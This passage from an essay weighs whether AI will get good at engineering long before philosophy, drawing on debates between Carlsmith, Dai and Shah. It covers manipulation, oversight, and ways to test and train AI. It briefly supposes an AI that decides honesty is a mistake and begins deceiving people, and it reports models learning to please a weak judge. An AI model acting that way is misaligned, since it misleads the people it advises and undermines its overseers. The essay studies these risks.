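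Few questions are permanent in this sense today, but new technology can make them so. For example, we don't need a policy for dividing up other solar systems until we can reach them. Carlsmith mentions that a wrong answer could become permanent in early decisions about settling space and about world government after AI overtakes people. If AI speeds up engineering, these decisions will come sooner. This is the best reason to believe P5, though it applies to a fairly short list of questions. Most of philosophy, including Newcomb's problem as people usually discuss it, has no such deadline. There could be exceptions, since Carlsmith thinks AI with the wrong decision theory might do catastrophic damage in a conflict or negotiation.

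### Whether people can stay in charge

People don't have to give these decisions to AI. A government that knows its AI is excellent at engineering but poor at philosophy can use it to design power stations and ignore its views on justice. If everyone did this, the gap would cause much less harm.

Bad advice about values may be harder to spot than a bad program, which usually fails in a way its users can see, because the advice may sound excellent. Before they talked, the researchers in Baig's study agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance, so individual experts may not notice that an AI's judgement is poor. People may also assume that a system that has proved a famous theorem is wise in general. And a company that ignores its AI's strategic advice could lose to one that follows it, at least when the advice is good for business in the short run.

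Rohin Shah, the safety researcher who debated the original essay with Dai, was most hopeful about the fifth route, in which AI stays obedient and the people overseeing it care about philosophy. He said he was very uncertain, and thought the question was more about people than about AI. He expected careful overseers to worry about their own values changing for the worse, because many people already do. They could tell the AI, which would then take care not to influence them badly.

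Dai objected that companies compete for customers. An AI that serves its users will do what they ask, including things that a careful philosopher would avoid. If companies or overseers can overrule users, they hold enormous power, which might corrupt them. Shah preferred overseers to have most of the power, with governments preventing users from seriously harming others, but agreed that power corrupting people was a problem.

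Shah also suggested that the overseers could ask the AI to help with the philosophy. The AI could hold back questions that might distort their values until the overseers had worked out a theory of how values become distorted. Dai answered that working out such a theory is itself philosophy. He doubted that AI would be much help with it if people hadn't made much progress on it by the time AI reached human level. Shah saw no reason to believe this and called it a crux of their disagreement.

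The fifth route therefore depends on C1. If AI will soon be good at philosophy, people only have to keep control for a few years before solving the problems with its help. They have to keep control for much longer if philosophy lags by decades, and they would do so with much better technology but little more wisdom than they have now. Dai thought it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years to solve the problems, and few institutions have kept to a single purpose for that long.

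### Persuasion has a verifier

People can usually tell within minutes whether an argument has persuaded someone, by asking or by seeing whether the person buys the product or signs the petition. It is much harder to check whether the argument was sound. If P1 is right, AI can therefore learn to persuade people faster than it learns to be right about disputed questions, and faster than people learn to defend themselves.

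Suppose people accept 70% of the sound arguments they meet and 30% of the unsound ones. If half of the arguments are sound, 70% of those they accept are sound. If AI makes arguments so easy to produce that only one in ten is sound, that share falls to about 21%. If training for persuasiveness also raises acceptance of unsound arguments from 30% to 60%, it falls to about 11%. In both cases, people accept sound arguments as often as before, but most of the arguments they accept are unsound.

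The example uses invented numbers and leaves out people's defences. They can ignore strangers, wait before deciding, or get their own AI to look for flaws. These defences work best when a flaw is easy to confirm, such as a false statistic in an argument about taxes. But if an argument about the moral standing of animals starts from the wrong premises, both sides' AIs can keep producing clever replies indefinitely.

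Dai saw two promising technical responses. Developers could build AI that distinguishes good arguments from merely persuasive ones, which requires a much better understanding of philosophical reasoning. Or they could build AI that can reverse the damage later by working out what idealised versions of people would have concluded. He admitted the second might also involve hard philosophical problems. He also thought any damage done before developers switched to such a design would probably be permanent.

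### Why manipulation can't wait

Carlsmith would leave most philosophical questions until people have obedient AI to help with them. He makes an exception for manipulation, because the whole time people were working on everything else, they would be using AI that could manipulate them.

The difference between manipulating people and persuading them fairly is unclear. Brainwashing is manipulation and showing someone a correct calculation isn't, but an emotional speech could be manipulation or fair persuasion. People manage with this vague distinction because they have roughly similar abilities. An advertiser can't predict how each customer will respond to every possible sentence. A highly capable AI might be able to, and then it couldn't avoid influencing people, because it would know what each way of presenting the facts would lead them to believe.

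Asking people what they consider acceptable is often a good way to resolve a philosophical question, but Carlsmith gives three reasons it may fail for an AI. The AI may have no time to ask. The situation may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as when a million programs interact with someone through a data structure that no person can read. And how the AI phrases the question may determine the answer.

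A developer doesn't need a perfect definition of a concept like honesty because, as Carlsmith notes, the concept only has to hold up under the pressure that a particular AI puts on it. He also notes that an AI that tries to behave honestly may cause fewer problems than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Extreme goals push an AI towards unusual cases, where small differences between its concept of honesty and ours matter most.

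Researchers could also test for part of the problem by having an AI argue for the right answer to some factual questions and the wrong answer to others, with people who don't know which is which. If it persuades them equally often in both cases, its methods don't depend on the truth. Developers could train against those methods, but they would again be relying on the training to carry over from checkable questions to others, such as moral and political ones. The test also wouldn't detect an AI that persuades people of true things by unfair means.

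Manipulation is the strongest case for P5 because it needs no assumptions about space travel or other universes. It also means C2 can be a narrower claim. The gap would be dangerous if AI became very good at changing people's minds before either people or AI could reliably say which ways of doing so are acceptable, even if AI weren't bad at philosophy in general.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought a world where this problem arises would already be absurdly dangerous, so it would be better not to build such AI. If so, the gap isn't the main danger, because an AI that can steer anyone it talks to would be a threat even if it were an excellent philosopher.

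### Problems that nobody is paid to solve

Companies invest in what their customers want, and customers want working software more than a correct account of consciousness. Dai pointed out in 2019 that AI could end up with a worse ratio of philosophical to technical ability than people have, just because developers invest much more in technical ability. This could happen even if philosophy were no harder to check than engineering.

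Shah replied that this would only continue an old pattern, since people have always spent more on technology than on philosophy. But if the imbalance is already a problem, speeding up both sides in proportion makes it worse in absolute terms. Suppose engineers' advances raise ten new moral questions a year and philosophers answer two. The backlog grows by eight questions a year. If AI makes both groups five times as productive, it grows by 40 a year.

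Obscure problems aren't always important. Some are obscure because they are confused or because nothing depends on them. If an obscure problem starts to cause visible harm, people will probably begin to work on it, as they did with sycophancy once chatbots had millions of users. The worrying cases are those where the harm stays invisible, such as a mistake about which beings can suffer. The victims might have no way to complain, and the people responsible would see nothing wrong.

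### Training, testing and prizes

The most direct response is to make AI better at philosophy sooner, for example by training it on the kind of human reasoning that Carlsmith recommends collecting. Developers could use tests such as the Conceptual Reasoning Index to check whether the training helps.

A more precise test would be cheap. Baig's researchers spent about 90 hours in total reading and discussing the 135 proposals to score them. At the same rate per pair, scoring 600 pairs would take about 590 hours and cut the standard error from 5 points to 2, provided the extra pairs came from new proposals. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, this would cost about $88,000, which is little for a leading AI company. A larger test would still measure agreement with experts, but it could show whether a model was getting closer to them, which is barely possible with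 92 pairs.

Researchers could also improve a test by carrying out the proposals in it. Most of the proposals in Baig's study describe projects that a small team could finish in months. The human proposals they were modelled on allowed four months and $15,000 of computing a month, so carrying out all 50 proposals in the test would cost about $3 million in computing, plus salaries. Researchers would still have to judge which results were important, but they would be comparing predictions with actual results instead of with other predictions.

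Prizes are also cheap, and they suit neglected subjects. Cotton-Barratt's essay competition brought in work that nobody was otherwise paying for. But judges have to choose the winners, so a prize draws attention to a problem without providing a new way to check the answers.

Getting better at philosophy could also make an AI less safe. Carlsmith mentions an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides after reflection that honesty is a mistake or that something else outweighs it, and begins to deceive people. A developer might prefer an AI that can discuss arguments against honesty but doesn't act on them. That lowers the risk, but the AI would also fail to act on a good argument for changing its behaviour.

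### Slowing engineering and reserving decisions

If engineering is too far ahead, people could slow it down. But a general slowdown in AI would also delay AI's progress in philosophy, so it would help only to the extent that people use the extra time to do philosophy themselves. A two-year slowdown might be long enough to agree on rules about manipulation, but it would make almost no difference to problems that need a century.

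Developers could instead keep improving AI's ability at philosophy while holding back its ability at engineering. They would have to separate two skills that share much of the same training, and give up progress in the more profitable one. Competitors would also have to agree to do the same, since any developer that kept improving AI's engineering would gain an advantage. People may also recognise the need too late, as Dai fears.

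Reserving certain decisions for people is a less demanding approach. A commenter on Dai's essay, avturchin, proposed that nobody act irreversibly on a philosophical answer. Different groups could live by different answers and change their minds, as individuals do. This gives up any good that could have come from acting sooner, but it avoids making one wrong answer permanent.

Such a rule helps because people can often agree on whether a decision is reversible even when they disagree about whether it is right. Philosophers who dispute the value of wild animals' lives can agree that extinction is permanent. But the rule doesn't protect anyone from harm in the meantime. A second commenter, Gurkenglas, pointed out that if everyone decides how to use their own share of resources, everyone may be horrified by what somebody else does with theirs. The rule also protects people only if the decisions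 really are theirs. If a committee must approve every permanent decision but gets all its information from one AI, it may just be approving what the AI has led it to want.

### Philosophy that only looks better

Training AI to do philosophy could make things worse if it improves the work's appearance more than its quality. Dai asked how people would know whether an AI that seemed helpful was helping them or misleading them. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, models learned to please a weak judge, which shows how easily work can seem better than it is.

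The size of the danger depends on how well people decide without AI. The dangerous period is when AI has become convincing but still makes worse decisions than the people it advises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people get 30% of important philosophical decisions wrong by themselves. An early AI gets 50% wrong, but people notice its faults and rely on it for only 10% of decisions, so 32% of all decisions are wrong. A later AI gets 40% wrong but sounds much better, so people rely on it for 80% of decisions. Now 38% of all decisions are wrong, even though the AI has improved. If the later AI got only 20% wrong, the same reliance would lower the total to 22%.

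Using the same AI everywhere adds to the risk. When people reason separately, some usually reject a popular mistake and can later persuade the rest. If everyone takes advice from the same few models and those models share an error, there may be nobody left to object.

This is a reason to train models to recognise what they don't know. It isn't a good reason to leave their philosophy alone, because people will ask for their advice anyway and training on other tasks will keep making them more articulate. In a later comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai described a narrow path to a pause in which AI systems realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what follows from that. He expects them to lack this ability by default, but thinks that may be somewhat easier to fix than bad philosophy. Developers could at least begin with questions that still divide careful experts, where a model's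 confidence would probably be unjustified.
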